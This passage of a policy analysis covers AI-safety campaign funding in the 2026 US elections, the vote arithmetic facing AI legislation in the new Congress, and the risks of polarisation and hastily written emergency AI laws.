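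Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million but later said the group could not use the money for election advertisements. Amodei gave $1 million himself. By late October the group and its allies had spent about $23 million on primaries. They also spent $3.5 million supporting Scott Wiener, who wrote several California AI laws and won a House seat in San Francisco.

On the other side, Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters rejected industry-backed candidates. It is hard to know how much the AI money mattered to either result. Wiener was a well-known Democrat in a very Democratic city, and Republicans lost nearly everywhere. Many of the advertisements were not about AI safety, so people who voted for the candidates they supported were not necessarily voting for an AI policy. Leading the Future's network ran some about immigration enforcement, and one from Public First Action praised Senator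 Marsha Blackburn's work on protecting children online.

The donations also create a conflict of interest among advocates of stricter rules. Public First Action's network spent almost $1 million supporting Celeste Maloy, who became the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act. There is no sign that this bought Anthropic the bill it wanted, since the SAFE AI Act is much stricter than the company's own draft. But a company that funds one side of the debate may expect lawmakers to listen to it when they decide which rules it must follow. Voters have good reason to ask who paid for a safety campaign, even if they agree with it.

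### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats will have 56 of the 100 senators, counting independents who sit with them, and at least 259 of the 435 House members, according to Lau and colleagues. Republicans will have at least 173 House members, with three seats undecided. Ordinary laws need only a majority in each chamber, but senators can delay most bills indefinitely with a filibuster unless 60 of them vote to end it. Overriding a veto takes more votes still.

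| What Democrats want to do | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Hold hearings, issue subpoenas or reject a nominee | A majority | None |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 senators | 60 − 56 = 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 senators | 67 − 56 = 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 members | 290 − 259 = 31, or 28 if Democrats win all three undecided seats |

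If every Democrat voted yes, ending a filibuster would take the votes of one in eleven Senate Republicans, and overriding a veto would take one in four. Each Democrat who votes no adds one to the number of Republicans needed. Democrats could often split, because some want to ban superintelligence and others only want audits.

The numbers for the override are based on every member voting. Congress last overrode Trump on 1 January 2021, when the Senate voted 81 to 13 and six senators did not vote. He had vetoed the annual defence bill, partly because it did not repeal a law that protects internet companies from lawsuits. It was the only one of his ten first-term vetoes that Congress overrode. This suggests that Republicans may defy him over a bill they consider essential, but they do not see most AI bills that way.

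A two-thirds majority is harder to win than some recent votes suggest. In November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and protect electricity customers from data centre costs, according to Crowell & Moring. Faster permits can help the industry, though, and the vote did not pass the bill. The Senate also voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws, but leaving the states free to regulate was much easier than agreeing on federal requirements.

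### Which measures might pass

Wiblin thinks some AI measures could get 70 to 90 votes in the Senate. He is most hopeful about protecting models from theft and tightening chip controls, and less certain about protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents and requiring kill switches. All of these would leave companies free to keep developing AI. Trump might also sign a mild version of some of them, since the Accord he signed accepts that its controls may later become law.

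Congress could also put a measure into a spending or defence bill, which a president would find politically difficult to veto. Money for CAISI would fit most naturally. A new licensing system would be much harder to add, because it would give opponents in both parties a reason to hold up the whole budget.

Several other bills have Republican support in at least one chamber. Josh Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy want to let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking. Liability could attract senators who distrust both technology companies and federal agencies, because courts would enforce it. A bill requiring developers to get approval for each release or prohibiting superintelligence would probably fail without Trump's agreement, even if it won a majority.

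Democrats can investigate without Republican votes. Wiblin wants committees to ask companies under oath which models they are training and whether they have hidden embarrassing test results. A witness who knowingly lies can go to prison. A hearing can give Congress evidence for a law, though it can't stop a model. The Senate can also reject nominees who oppose AI rules, but the president would choose their replacements.

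### Whether making it a campaign issue helps

Elections have drawn politicians' attention to AI. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had called his state the future "epicenter of AI development", but when the public turned against data centres, he announced that Texas would stop issuing permits for them. He still lost the election. Some winners are bringing more ambitious plans to Washington. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed, a Michigan Democrat, wants to ban both superintelligence and recursive self-improvement, according to Crowell & Moring.

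The AI safety movement may need a broader base of support to get what it wants, as Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues. Experts had published warnings for years before most members of Congress took them up. A company can ignore an expert more easily than a legislator can ignore thousands of voters, so Hibbard was right that a public movement could change what government does.

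But an issue can lose support in one party by becoming the other party's cause, as happened with climate change. The sociologists Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright found that in 1997 about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought global warming had already begun to have effects. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans. AI safety may follow the same path if Democrats use it mainly to attack Trump. Democrats would need Republican votes to override a veto, so they would lose more by driving away eleven Republican senators who might join them than they would gain by pleasing their own voters.

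Attention can also arrive too suddenly. Wiblin expects that stricter laws will only pass after another shocking incident, when many legislators who know little about AI would have to act within days or weeks. He thinks the public might want to punish the companies, and that a simple slogan such as "ban superintelligence" would dominate the debate. But a law banning superintelligence has to define it, and people in a hurry are likely to do that badly.

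Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, with only one senator voting against it. The government later used one section of the act to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the act had never authorised this. Congress had set an expiry date for 16 of the act's surveillance provisions so that it would have to reconsider them, but in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date would be a sensible part of an emergency AI law, but it would be much less useful than a good draft written before the emergency.
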